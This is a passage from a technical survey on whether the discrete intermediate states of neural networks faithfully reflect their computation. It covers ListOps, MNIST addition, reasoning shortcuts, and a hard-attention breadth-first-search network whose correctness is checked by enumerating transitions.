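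They tracked three quantities:

- The soft loss, which is the error of the network as trained.
- The discrepancy, which is the hard loss minus the soft loss, with the hard loss computed by taking the top option in every selection.
- The agreement, which is the share of selections whose top option is already the one the network will have at the end of training.

The soft loss fell first, and the discrepancy fell slightly later, as the agreement approached 1. The delay was clearest on the harder tasks. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as two stages, in which the network first finds a solution that uses blends and then settles on discrete selections.

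Some of the pattern follows from the method. Agreement has to reach 1 in the last epoch because it compares the selections with their own final state, and the discrepancy has to shrink as the temperature falls because the soft network turns into the hard one. The order of events is more informative. For a while the network has a low loss, even though its top selections perform worse when used alone and some of them will still change. Reading off the top option at each selection during that period would give a definite, readable description of a computation that the network wasn't carrying out, so a low training loss doesn't show that the steps are ready to read.

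The speed of the transition also matters. On one of the mechanics tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained a network with many more modules than it needed, so that several competed to do the same job. The final training error was 3.69 × 10⁻³ when the temperature fell over 25 epochs, 2.35 × 10⁻⁶ over 50 epochs, and 3.94 × 10⁻⁷ over 100 epochs. The slower schedules gave the redundant modules more time to converge to a valid discrete solution.

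## Experiments in which the model learns its steps from answers alone

Even when a network with discrete steps trains well, its steps can hold wrong values, or right values under misleading labels. Both problems are more likely when the training data contain only questions and final answers, because the steps then affect the loss only through the answer. Friede and Niepert trained such networks on ListOps, paths through a knowledge graph, and the addition of handwritten digits, but graded the intermediate values only on ListOps.

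### Correct answers and incorrect steps in ListOps

The training set had 100,000 expressions built from max, min and median, 20,000 at each depth from 1 to 5. The network had to learn the nesting as well as the arithmetic. Two recurrent networks processed the tokens and scored every possible link between them, and a Gumbel-softmax then selected one parent for each token. The graph network sent messages from children to parents along these links for five rounds, discretizing every node to a digit after each of the first four. The final vector at the outermost operation gave the answer.

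Overwriting a node's vector with a digit would erase the information that the node is a max or a min, so every round also uses the node's original token. This input bypasses the discrete values, but at an operation node it carries only the operation's name and none of the results.

The table compares this network with a similar one with continuous node vectors, and with an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the expression from left to right without building a tree. Edge precision is the share of links that match the true tree. The figures are percentages, averaged over eight runs. The spread across runs is at most 2.4 points, except at depth 10, where it reaches 4.9.

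| Network | Task accuracy | Edge precision | Intermediate accuracy | Accuracy at depth 8 | Accuracy at depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete, τ = 1 | 96.1 | 82.3 | 70.9 | 92.6 | 86.9 |
| Discrete, τ = 2 | 96.3 | 76.8 | 62.9 | 92.7 | 88.7 |
| Continuous | 96.8 | 77.4 | – | 84.3 | 75.4 |
| LSTM | 91.5 | – | – | 83.7 | 76.9 |
| Discrete, given the true tree | 99.8 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
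| Continuous, given the true tree | 98.7 | 100 | – | 86.4 | 71.0 |

At temperature τ = 1, the discrete network gets 96.1% of the answers right but only 70.9% of the intermediate values. At τ = 2, its accuracy is slightly higher on the answers but eight points lower on the intermediate values, so choosing the temperature by task accuracy would favour the network with less accurate steps.

The parsing mistake in max[2 max[4 7]] leaves the answer unchanged but produces a wrong intermediate step. When the 7 is attached to the outer max, the inner list contains only the 4, so its value is 4 instead of 7. Both trees have the same loss, so training on this example does not favor the correct one. Friede and Niepert attribute the gap between task accuracy and edge precision mainly to examples like this. The same mistake can occur with a min inside a min.

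Removing the two training remedies gives a more extreme case. Intermediate accuracy was only 29.4% without the dropped shortcuts and 12.7% without either remedy, when picking digits at random would give 10%. Yet even without either remedy, the network got more than half of the answers right.

A value that counts as wrong here may still accurately record what the network did. In the example with the misplaced 7, the inner node holds a 4, which is the correct value of max[4], so the network could be doing the arithmetic perfectly on the wrong tree. This is plausible because the same architecture, when given the true tree, reached 99.9% intermediate accuracy after learning from answers alone. But that figure comes from a separately trained network. A direct test would recompute every inner value on the tree that the first network chose and compare the results with its digits. Friede and Niepert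 graded the digits only against the true expression.

### How the intermediate values were read

According to the paper's supplement, Friede and Niepert measured the intermediate accuracy after the last round, by comparing the logits at all operation nodes with the true results. These logits come from the same classifier that produces the discrete steps, but no later round receives them. Friede and Niepert give no separate score for the digits that the network passes on after rounds one to four.

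This matters because a node's digit can change from round to round. In max[2 9 min[4 7] 0], the min can reach its value of 4 in the first round, and the outer max can use it in the second. If the min node held a 4 after the first round and a 7 after the fifth, the measure would count an error, although the parent had received the right value when it first needed it. The measure could also count a node as correct when it had held the wrong digit at the time its parent needed it. Nodes high in the tree also have to hold some digit before their inputs are ready. After the first round, the outer max has a digit that can't yet depend on the value of the min. Someone reading the states in order would need to know which digits were finished results and which were placeholders.

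The measure also seems to include the outermost operation, whose value is the answer. If so, accuracy on the inner lists alone is below 70.9%, because the outermost value is right 96.1% of the time.

The experiment shows that the intermediate values can be read and graded, and that most of them were right by the end. It doesn't show that discretization made them more accurate, because the table gives no intermediate accuracy for the continuous network, although the same classifier could have read that network's node vectors after the last round. Friede and Niepert also didn't overwrite any digits to see whether the answer would change to match, so the experiment doesn't show how much the answers depend on the digits.

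### Longer expressions

For expressions of depth 8 and 10, Friede and Niepert ran the trained networks for 8 and 10 rounds instead of 5. The discrete networks outperformed the continuous one by about 8 points at depth 8 and by 11 to 13 points at depth 10.

The likely reason is that rounding to a digit removes small errors. Each round of the discrete network starts from the same ten embeddings as in training, whereas a continuous vector can drift further from the values seen in training with every round. The results for the networks given the true tree fit this explanation. Neither network could make a mistake about the nesting, yet the continuous one fell from 98.7% to 71.0% while the discrete one stayed above 99% at every depth. The discrete network without the true tree lost accuracy on deeper expressions, so its remaining errors there probably come from parsing.

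However, the comparison is confounded because the discrete network uses each node's original token in every round, while the continuous network uses it only in the first round and then relies on the node's current vector. Part of the continuous network's decline could therefore come from a gradual loss of information about which operation each node performs. Testing a continuous network that also uses the original tokens in every round would separate the two explanations.

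Good extrapolation is some evidence that the network learned reusable steps, since a network that had learned a separate trick for each depth would not be expected to succeed at depth 10. But Friede and Niepert do not report the accuracy of the intermediate digits at depths 8 and 10, so it is unclear whether these digits remain as accurate as the answers.

### Paths through a knowledge graph

In a path query, the network receives a starting entity and a sequence of relations and has to find the entity they lead to. A query might start from a person, follow "born in" to a city and then "located in" to a country. After each relation, the network scores every entity in the graph as a possible next step, selects one and continues from its embedding, so each intermediate step is a named entity.

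Friede and Niepert tested this on paths from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and Freebase, a database of general facts. The correct entity was among the network's top ten candidates for 64.3% of the WordNet queries and 68.7% of the Freebase queries. The best of three older models without discrete steps reached 54.3% and 50.5%, and CoKE, a transformer, reached 67.9% and 77.7%. When the training paths had only a single relation, the discrete network did better than CoKE, reaching 52.2% and 63.9% while CoKE fell to 16.7% and 37.3%.

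A further experiment on a subset of Freebase compared the same scoring function with and without discretization, after training on paths of up to five relations. The metric was mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/r over the queries, where r is the rank of the correct entity. It is 100% if the correct entity always comes first. On paths of ten relations, the discrete network scored 54.7% and the continuous one 9.7%. On single relations, the discrete network scored lower, with 26.8% against 31.3%. Single-relation queries were harder because they covered only facts missing from the training data, while longer paths could include known facts.

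The results support using discrete steps to keep long chains on track, but they don't directly measure whether the intermediate entities are correct. As in ListOps, a wrong step can lead to a right answer. If the network picks Lyon as the birthplace of someone born in Paris, it can still answer "France". A relation can also have several correct results, such as a person's children, and a discrete step can continue with only one. Each intermediate entity could be checked against the graph, but the paper reports only the rank of the final answer.

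### Whether a code means what its label suggests

On ListOps, the question was whether the digit at a step is correct. For the addition of handwritten digits, we must first ask whether the code called 3 represents the digit three at all. The network receives two MNIST images and learns from their sum. An image encoder assigns each image one of 19 codes, numbered 0 to 18, and a small learned addition module predicts the sum from the embeddings of the two codes.

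The network reached 98.10% accuracy. DeepProbLog, which feeds a neural digit classifier into a logic program, reached 98.17%, but its program already contains the rule for addition. Friede and Niepert list their network as interpretable because its discrete codes can be read directly from the encoder. They do not report comparing the codes with the digits in the images.

Task accuracy can't stand in for that comparison. Let c(x) be the code for image x, and let A be the addition module. For any reshuffling π of the codes, define a second network by

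c′(x) = π(c(x)) and A′(a, b) = A(π⁻¹(a), π⁻¹(b))

Its encoder assigns reshuffled codes, and its addition module undoes the reshuffling before adding. The two networks give the same answer to every question:

A′(c′(x₁), c′(x₂)) = A(c(x₁), c(x₂))

For example, if π swaps 3 and 5, an image of a three gets code 5 and the second network still adds correctly. There are 19!/9!, or about 335 billion, ways to give each of the ten digits its own code from the 19 available, and only one matches the labels.

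DeepProbLog doesn't have this freedom because its addition rule is fixed. Two images of the digit d must add up to 2d. If the classifier labels both c, the program returns 2c, which is correct only if c = d.

Friede and Niepert's network uses the same vocabulary for its steps and its answers. One matrix provides the embeddings of the codes and also classifies the final sum, so row 5 stands for the answer "5" at the output. Row 5 can still stand for a different digit in the steps, because the addition module comes between the two uses of the matrix. If the module receives row 5 for images of a three, it can learn to treat that row as a three. Sharing the matrix may make the intended labels easier to learn, but the task doesn't require them.

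High accuracy shows that different digits get different codes. If threes and fives shared a code, the network would have to guess whenever one of them appeared. With ten equally common digits, 32% of pairs contain exactly one three or five and 4% contain two. Even the best guesses would be wrong half the time in both cases, which limits accuracy to about 82%. An accuracy of 98.10% therefore rules out a shared code, but it doesn't show whether the network labels a three "3" or "5".

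Relabelling happens in practice. In *Deep Symbolic Learning*, Daniele, Campari and colleagues (2022) trained a system on the same addition task, and it learned both the digit classifier and the addition rule from the sums. The classifier selects one symbol per image, and the system looks up the pair of symbols in a learned table. The system reached 98.8% accuracy. Almost every digit had its own symbol, but the assignment was random. Daniele and colleagues then used the digit labels to find the reordering that best matched symbols to digits. Applying the same reordering to the table gave readable rules for addition.

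The symbols were consistent even before anyone had matched them to digits. Daniele and colleagues kept the trained classifier, replaced the addition table with an empty one and trained the system on subtraction, using a single example for each pair of digits. It reached 98.1% accuracy. A version with separate classifiers for the two images and 20 available symbols also learned addition, with 97.9% accuracy, and didn't require specifying in advance that there are ten digits.

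ListOps is different because the same function processes both the intermediate digits and the original ones, with no separate module between them. Suppose the network used code 5 for inner lists with the value 3. The outer max in max[4 max[3 2]] would then receive 4 and 5, the same inputs as in max[4 5], even though the correct answer is 4 for the first expression and 5 for the second. Relabelling the input digits to match wouldn't help. The same function has to compute max in every round, so the new labels would have to keep the digits in order, and only the original labels do. A shared vocabulary can therefore fix what a code means, provided the same part of the network must handle codes and known inputs interchangeably. The knowledge-graph network is similarly constrained, because it uses the same embedding table for starting and intermediate entities, and its training data include single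 relations.

### Renamed concepts and lost ones

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, analyse the problem more generally, for models that learn both to map an input to discrete concepts and to infer the answer from those concepts. They call concepts learned without labels "anonymous", because a person has to find out afterwards which is which. They say a model has the intended semantics if its concepts match the true ones up to reordering and reversible renaming, and its inference layer undoes these changes before applying the correct rule.

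By this standard, the shuffled symbols of Daniele and colleagues are harmless, because a few labelled images are enough to restore their names. Bortolotti and colleagues describe a more serious failure, which they call a joint reasoning shortcut, in which the model fits the training data perfectly but lacks the intended semantics. In their example, the model has to say whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd, and the training pairs are all even–even, odd–odd or odd–even. The model can reduce each digit to its parity, 0 or 1, and subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but gives −1 instead of 1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. Renaming the two concepts cannot recover the ten digits, because the encoder has kept only their parity.

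Whether this can happen depends on how much information the answer carries about the steps. To predict the sum of two digits, from 0 to 18, the encoder must distinguish all ten digits, but to predict whether the sum is odd or even, it only has to separate odd digits from even ones. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that the number of such shortcuts can grow exponentially and give conditions under which none exist. In their experiments, existing remedies often failed to meet those conditions.

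A fixed inference rule only partly constrains what a model's symbols mean. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a driving system with the rule that a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Since the rule treats the two alike, the system can report a red light whenever it detects a pedestrian and still stop every time. The error shows up if the rule changes, for instance if an emergency vehicle may pass a red light when the road is clear of pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues observe that people tend to assume a symbol means what its name suggests, because in an ordinary logic program it does.

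### Breadth-first search without step supervision

In the tasks so far, the designers knew how many values a step should have. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) studied how a network uses its discrete states when nobody specifies what they are for. Their main experiments trained networks on the correct states at every step, with perfect results. A smaller experiment removed this supervision and trained only on the output of breadth-first search.

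Breadth-first search explores a graph in layers, starting with the neighbours of a chosen node, then their neighbours, and so on. The network must output a pointer from each node to its parent, the neighbour in the previous layer with the smallest index. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova chose this algorithm because it takes few steps and needs few states. They searched over the size of the training graphs, the number of states, the temperature schedule and the length of training, but no network reached a perfect validation score.

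The best networks tended to use their node states to number the layers, with one state for nodes at distance 1 from the start, another for distance 2, and so on. In a network with k node states, the states no longer followed the search beyond distance k, and most of the correct pointers were in the first k layers.

Counting layers is a sensible way to search a small graph, and in some respects more informative than the standard algorithm, which only has to record whether the search has reached a node. But a larger graph can have more layers than the model has numbers for, while "reached" and "not reached" work at any distance. According to Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, two states for nodes and two for edges are enough. ListOps also needs only a fixed set of values, the ten digits, at any depth.

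They conclude that such networks should have as few states as possible. A network with enough states can get a perfect validation score by numbering the layers and still fail on larger graphs. With very few states, it can't store the distance, so a perfect score on sufficiently varied validation data would imply that the solution works on graphs of any size. This argument depends on reaching a perfect score, which none of their networks did. They leave learning without step supervision to future work.

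Rodionov and Prokhorenkova describe the states informally and give no figures for how often a state matched a layer. Still, their analysis is a good example of how inspection can help even when a network fails. They compared the states, which had no assigned meaning, with distances in the graph and found a probable reason why the network would not generalize.

More recent work on sorting suggests that discrete states are a weak guide to the intended algorithm even when training supervises most of the computation. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) built a network for insertion sort, which takes one number at a time and moves it left until it reaches its place. After every step, each position has one of six discrete states that mark its role, such as holding the number being moved. Training provided the correct states and the correct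 order of the numbers at every step.

With only that supervision, the network sorted 0% of sequences correctly, even at the training length of 16. It failed because it didn't learn to decide reliably when a number had reached its place and the next one should start, although it had all the information needed to do so. When Mylonas and Spyropoulos added a training signal for whether the current number should keep moving, the network sorted every test sequence correctly, including those of length 128.

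## Experiments with supervised steps, and proof by checking every transition

A network trained only on answers can use its discrete states in ways nobody intended. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova avoid this in their main experiments with step supervision, which also trains the network on the correct intermediate states. In their field, neural algorithmic reasoning, researchers train networks to execute classic algorithms such as breadth-first search. The extra training data, called hints, are easy to produce because a program can run the algorithm on every training graph and record each node's correct state after each step. The aim is a network that, like the algorithm, works on graphs much larger than those in training.

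*Algorithmic Concept-Based Explainable Reasoning* (2022) gave a graph network named concepts for breadth-first search, such as "has been visited" and "has a visited neighbour", and extracted rules from them. The rules still held on graphs five times larger, but they could fail on a graph that wasn't tested. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova instead restrict their network so tightly that a person can check every situation in which it has to act.

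### A network with finitely many states

For breadth-first search, a node is either discovered or not discovered. An edge is either a pointer from a node to its parent or not a pointer. At first, only the starting node is discovered. In each step, every node scores its neighbours and itself, selects one of them, and receives a message that depends only on the selected node's state. Two small feedforward networks then update the nodes and edges:

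- new xᵢ = Discretize(F(xᵢ, Mᵢ))
- new eᵢⱼ = Discretize(G(eᵢⱼ, aⱼᵢVᵢ, aᵢⱼVⱼ))

Here xᵢ is the state of node i, eᵢⱼ is the state of the edge from j to i, and Vⱼ is node j's message. The weight aᵢⱼ is 1 if node i selects node j and 0 otherwise, and Mᵢ is the message from the selected node.

This selection is called hard attention. Ordinary attention would give the node a weighted average of all the messages, and the weights would change with the size of the graph. Suppose the right neighbour's score is 5 points higher than every other candidate's. A softmax gives it 91% of the weight among 16 candidates, but only 8% among 1,600. On large graphs, a network trained on small ones would then receive messages unlike those in its training. With hard attention, the node receives only the right neighbour's message in both cases.

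Training uses Gumbel-softmax for both the selections and the states. The temperature falls from 3.0 to 0.01, by a constant factor at every training step. At test time, the network uses the argmax.

Step supervision makes a chain much easier to train. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova use teacher forcing, so each step in training starts from the correct state instead of the network's own previous output. An early mistake therefore can't affect later steps, and the network gets direct feedback on each step without gradients having to pass through the whole chain. But they don't supervise the choice of neighbour, which the network has to learn from how its selection affects the next states.

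A finite set of states can't hold arbitrary edge weights or the node indices of an arbitrarily large graph, so the network keeps these numbers in a separate flow, where they affect only which neighbour is selected. The network marks an edge if its number is the smallest or largest, depending on the task, and the attention can use the mark to break ties. In breadth-first search, the number is the neighbour's index.

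Shortest-path algorithms also have to add up distances. A separate module does this with ordinary arithmetic, while the discrete states determine whether to keep a number, increment it, or send it along an edge and add it there. The network therefore has to learn when to add, but not how. This separate flow of numbers is also a possible side channel.

### Scores on graphs a hundred times larger

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained networks on six graph problems, using random graphs with at most 16 nodes. Training a network for one problem took 1,000 optimization steps and less than an hour on one graphics processor. They tested the networks on graphs with up to 1,600 nodes. The table compares their results at 1,600 nodes with those of the Pointer Graph Network, the better of two continuous baselines. All figures are percentages, averaged over five runs.

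| Problem | Baseline: nodes correct | Baseline: whole graphs correct | Discrete network: whole graphs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 98.5 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Depth-first search | 23.1 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Shortest paths | 84.5 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Minimum spanning tree | 66.8 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Maximum independent set | 98.9 | 5.2 | 100 |
| Eccentricity | – | 83.0 | 100 |

Accuracy per node can be misleading, as the two baseline columns show. With 98.5% of nodes correct, a graph of 1,600 nodes still has about 24 errors, and the baseline didn't solve a single whole graph in breadth-first search. The discrete networks also scored 100% at every smaller size. A single discrete network trained on all six problems got perfect scores too.

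In a separate test of four of the problems on 64-node graphs, more recent continuous models came closer to the discrete network, which scored 100% on all four. One of these models, G-ForgetNet, got 99.96% of the nodes right in breadth-first search, but only 95.19% in the spanning-tree problem and 74.31% in depth-first search.

Without discretization, the same architecture did no better than the baselines on any task. Step supervision and the separate treatment of numbers therefore don't explain the perfect scores by themselves. But Rodionov and Prokhorenkova report this result in a single sentence without figures, so it isn't clear how far the continuous version fell short or where its errors began.

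### Every case of breadth-first search

Even a perfect test score covers only the graphs in the test set, but a finite check of the discrete network can cover all graphs. In the simplest version, the network has a single attention head, so each node makes one selection per step. It also has no virtual node, the extra node that exchanges messages with all the others in the experiments.

According to the node formula, a node's next state depends on its current state and on the state of the node it selected. With two possible values for each, there are 2 × 2 = 4 cases:

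| Current state | State of the selected node | Correct next state |
|---|---|---|
| Not discovered | Not discovered | Not discovered |
| Not discovered | Discovered | Discovered |
| Discovered | Not discovered | Discovered |
| Discovered | Discovered | Discovered |

An inspector feeds each of the four combinations into the trained network F and compares the output with the last column. These are the only input vectors F will receive in use, so the inspector doesn't need to check any values in between.

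An edge also has two states, and its update depends on its current state and two messages, the one node j received from node i and the one i received from j. Each message can be absent, from a discovered node, or from an undiscovered node, so there are at most 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 cases. For example, if an undiscovered node selects a discovered neighbour, the edge between them should become a pointer.

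These checks show that the network updates the states correctly after each selection, but the selections also have to be right. An undiscovered node with discovered neighbours must select the one with the smallest index. The attention score depends on the states of the two nodes, the state of the edge, and the presence or absence of the mark. These are four inputs with two values each, so the network can produce at most 2⁴ = 16 different scores. For an undiscovered node, two comparisons matter:

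- An edge from a discovered neighbour must score higher than an edge from an undiscovered one, even if only the latter has the mark. Otherwise a small index could outweigh the search state.
- Among edges from discovered neighbours, the marked edge must score higher than the unmarked ones.

The architecture doesn't guarantee either of these. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova point out that the mark is only an extra input to the attention, so a trained network could give a marked edge a lower score. They therefore check that the mark raises the score for every pair of states. The marks also have to be right, because if an undiscovered neighbour with a still smaller index took the only mark, the discovered neighbours would tie.

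Nodes that already have a parent must also be checked. The edge formula doesn't include the selecting node's own state unless the neighbour has also selected that node. If a discovered node selected a second discovered neighbour, the edge update could receive the same inputs as for a newly found parent, and the node could end up with two pointers. To avoid this, the network must have learned to select an edge that leaves the existing pointer alone, such as the pointer itself, and the 16 scores also show whether it has.

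If the network passes all these checks, the guarantee follows by induction. If every state is correct after some step, every node then selects the right message, because the scores depend only on the states and the marks. The node and edge updates then produce correct new states, because each update is one of the cases already checked. The initial states are correct, so all later ones are too. The proof also covers larger graphs, because they repeat the same cases without adding new ones.

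Breadth-first search is correct on every graph, so the network is too, if it runs for enough steps. In the experiments, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova set the number of steps to the length of the original algorithm's run, so the network doesn't decide when to stop.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova report that they verified the state transitions of their trained models by hand and confirmed that the attention uses the marks as intended. A lay summary on the ICML website describes networks that "will always produce correct results, no matter the input". Strictly, this applies only to a trained network that has passed the check. They don't guarantee that training will produce such a network, although they found training robust to changes in the settings. In *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025)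 analyse mathematically whether training can lead to exact execution of instructions written in binary.

The enumeration is much stronger evidence of faithfulness than accuracy on intermediate states is. It covers combinations of states that may never occur in a correct run, so it also predicts what the network would do if an experimenter overwrote a state. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that F and G are opaque. Four cases fully describe what F does, so nobody needs to know how its weights turn two states into a third.

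With k node states and h attention heads, a node receives h messages, and its update has kʰ⁺¹ cases to check. Two states and two heads give 8 cases, while ten states and three heads give 10,000. A program can easily check that many, though doing so by hand would be tedious. With soft attention, the number of cases would have no fixed limit, because a node would receive a blend of its neighbours' messages, and the number of possible blends would grow with the number of neighbours.

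### Modular arithmetic with a readable state

Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, combine step supervision and discrete states in a network with ordinary soft attention. The input is a list of equations in arithmetic modulo 23, where every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. Some variables have given values, and the others depend on earlier variables through addition, subtraction or multiplication. For example:

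- x₇ = 20, x₄₂ = 2, x₈₈ = 6 and x₁₁₅ = 14
- x₂₃ = x₇ + x₄₂ = 22
- x₅₅ = x₈₈ × x₁₁₅ = 84, which leaves 15

An example counts as solved only if the network finds the correct value of every variable. Altabaa and colleagues trained on problems with up to 32 variables and tested on problems with up to 128.

Their network is a recurrent transformer, which repeatedly applies the same block of layers to the whole list. In the intended algorithm, each iteration solves one more level of dependencies. In the example, the first iteration fills in the four given values and the second computes x₂₃ and x₅₅. Problems with longer chains of dependencies get more iterations.

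After every iteration, an argmax reduces each token's vector to four labels: its syntactic role, the variable it names, the operation it stands for, and its value. An embedding table then turns the labels back into a vector for the next iteration. For example, the token for x₂₃ starts as "variable, x₂₃, no operation, empty", and its value label should be 22 after the second iteration.

The training loss at iteration t covers the values of all variables that can be computed in t iterations and ignores those of deeper variables. A number that appears at a deeper variable before its value can be computed is therefore only a placeholder, like the early digits in Friede and Niepert's ListOps network.

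Altabaa and colleagues explain in their appendix that the network can learn despite the argmax because they train it with teacher forcing, as Rodionov and Prokhorenkova do. Each iteration can start from the correct labels and be trained on its own loss. They name no gradient estimator such as Gumbel-softmax, and this kind of training doesn't need one between iterations.

The main comparison involves four versions of the model:

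| Version | What one step passes to the next | Performance on larger problems |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Written tokens, one at a time | Near-perfect up to 32 variables, some success at about 40, then a rapid decline |
| Supervised, continuous | A vector for each token | Better than chain of thought, but slowly declining with size |
| Supervised, discrete | Four labels for each token | Significantly better than the continuous version |
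| Supervised, discrete, self-correcting | Four labels for each token | Near-perfect at all sizes up to 128 |

Chain-of-thought models, which write out intermediate results before the answer, also pass on discrete symbols and were supervised on their steps, but they generalized less well. Discreteness alone therefore doesn't produce good generalization. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the difference to the recurrent design, which repeats one operation on the whole problem instead of writing a longer and longer text. Some chain-of-thought models copied the equations correctly but made mistakes in the arithmetic.

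The continuous version is a closer comparison because it has the same recurrent design and supervision. Altabaa and colleagues attribute its decline to noise that builds up in the vectors, which discretization removes after every iteration. The results on deep ListOps expressions are consistent with this explanation. However, discretization also makes teacher forcing possible here, so the two versions probably differ in how they were trained as well as in what they pass between iterations. A discrete version trained without teacher forcing would show how much each difference contributes.

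To train the self-correcting version, Altabaa and colleagues randomly corrupt some of the values in the discrete state, and the network has to detect and repair them before continuing. This had no significant benefit with two layers in the recurrent block, but with four layers it led to the near-perfect results.

Self-correction makes one test of faithfulness harder to interpret. If an experimenter overwrites the 22 at x₂₃ with a 5, the network should restore the 22 in the next iteration, and the final answers may not change. Unchanged answers would normally suggest that the answers don't depend on the state at x₂₃. Here they could also mean that the network corrected the edit, even though later variables do take the value of x₂₃ from that state.

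### What the state leaves out

Altabaa and colleagues also examined how one of their networks computes its values. They used a two-layer discrete model without self-correction, taken from the best of several training runs, which solved 99.98% of the problems in the test set of larger sizes. They added an equation of the form a + b + c = d to the end of each test problem, then varied the names or values of a, b and c one at a time to see which parts of the network responded.

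In the first layer, separate groups of attention heads copy the names of the three variables to the position of d. For example, two of the 16 heads respond to the name of a, and another two to the name of b. The matrices that these heads use to copy information amplify the embeddings of variable names by a factor of about 15, and those of other labels by about 5. In the second layer, other groups of heads use the names to find the variables in earlier equations and copy their values.

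The final feedforward layer adds the three values, and it does so with waves. Altabaa and colleagues ran it on all 23³ = 12,167 combinations of values and split its activity into frequencies. As the signal passed through the layer, a constant term shrank and terms of the following form grew:

cos(2πf(a + b + c)/23)

Here f is a whole number from 1 to 22. A cosine repeats after a full turn, so these terms are the same for 25 as for 2. The values 7, 15 and 3 add up to 25, which therefore gives the right answer, 2, without a separate step that subtracts 23.

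The discrete states show 7, 15 and 3 at the three variables and then 2 at d. They would be the same if the network used a lookup table, or added the numbers and subtracted 23. They record what the network computed at each variable but not how, which the experimenters found through a separate analysis of attention heads and frequencies. The discrete states made that analysis easier, because the experimenters knew where each value was and could vary it cleanly.

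The analysis also indicates that once the network has computed a value, later iterations only carry it forward and do not confirm it, since the attention heads no longer focus on the variables in the equation. Seeing the same value in many iterations is therefore no better evidence that it is correct than seeing it in one.

Altabaa and colleagues also used this map of the network to find the causes of its mistakes. They found 40 errors in about 23,000 test problems with 128 variables. In 30 of these, the network retrieved the right values but added them incorrectly. In 9, it looked at the wrong variable, and in 1, it failed to copy a value. A reader with only the discrete states could identify the first wrong value but couldn't tell which of these causes produced it.

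Unlike the breadth-first search network, this model is not guaranteed to be correct on every input. Running all combinations of three values covers the addition in a fixed context, but the soft attention also takes in the rest of the equations, which can vary without limit. The lack of a guarantee matters because a network can follow the right algorithm almost everywhere and still fail occasionally, as the 40 errors show. A proof by enumeration requires both the states and the information that reaches each update to be finite. In Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's network, hard attention keeps that information finite.

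### Whether supervision writes the explanation in advance

In both studies, the researchers chose the meaning of the states before training. The loss compares each state with the correct one by name, so a network that swapped "discovered" and "not discovered" would have a high loss at almost every step. The network therefore can't relabel its states freely, as it can relabel its codes when it learns to add handwritten digits from sums alone. But one could object that finding the states of breadth-first search in a trained network is little evidence of how it works, because the researchers trained it to show them.

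The objection holds for many supervised networks. In the continuous version of Altabaa and colleagues' model, a readout layer predicts the value of each variable from its vector, and the loss rewards correct predictions. But the next iteration receives the vector, which can contain much more than the predicted value. So the readout could be perfectly accurate while later iterations relied on other information in the vector.

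The earlier *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2023) found a problem of this kind. A model trained with hints followed the steps of the original algorithm but didn't capture exactly how those steps determine the final result. The hints were correct and readable, but they didn't fully explain how the model reached its answer. The paper also found that models trained without hints tended to do more of the work in parallel. Hints can thus push a network towards the textbook procedure when another would suit it better.

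Discretization answers part of the objection, because the next step then receives the named state itself instead of the vector behind it. Enumerating every transition answers more of it, because the check uses the trained weights and does not assume that training succeeded. Supervision on the states alone was not enough for the insertion-sort network of Mylonas and Spyropoulos, for example. A network with a low training loss could still fail in a rare case, which the enumeration would find. The enumeration also covers behaviour that was not directly supervised, such as the choice of neighbour and the use of the marks.

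Part of the objection remains. Enumeration proves that the network carries out the algorithm its designers had in mind, but they must already know that algorithm to produce the hints and the table of correct transitions. A reader of the states therefore gains assurance about the network but learns no new algorithm. For problems without a known algorithm, there are no hints, and a network has to learn from answers alone.

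### What hard selection cannot express

The restrictions that make the proof possible also limit what the network can compute. With hard attention, a node receives one neighbour's message per head, so it can't average the values of all its neighbours in a single step, as ordinary attention can. The discrete network can compute the average over several steps, but for some algorithms in CLRS-30, the field's standard benchmark, the hints change in ways the network can't reproduce in one step.

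Rodionov and Prokhorenkova chose the six problems within these limits. For depth-first search, they had to rewrite the benchmark's hints because the originals included information about the whole graph, which the network has no state for. They expect that further components, such as global states and ways for different numbers to interact, would extend the method to more algorithms. The module that updates the numbers would also need more operations than keeping, incrementing, moving and adding. Each new component would add cases to check, and a component that blended information from many nodes would need a different kind of proof.

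## Converting a whole discrete model into a readable program

Checking every transition confirms that a network follows an algorithm the inspector already knows. To find out which algorithm a network has learned, researchers have tried translating the whole trained network into code and reading the code. An exact translation restates each part of the network, so the two agree on every input. A fitted translation is code that agrees with the network on the inputs tried so far.

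An older version of the idea turns recurrent networks into finite-state machines, which have a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. A machine that tracks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones needs two states, even and odd, and four table entries, because a 0 keeps the state and a 1 switches it. A researcher can extract such a table by running a trained network on many strings, grouping similar hidden vectors, and recording which group follows which. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) points out that work on extracting these machines has focused largely on recurrent networks.

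Grouping the vectors after training produces a machine that only approximates the network, because two vectors in the same group can still differ. Over a long string, that difference can grow until the network and the machine give different outputs. The table is exact only if the network itself replaces its vector with a single representative of the group after every symbol.

### A transformer that translates into Python

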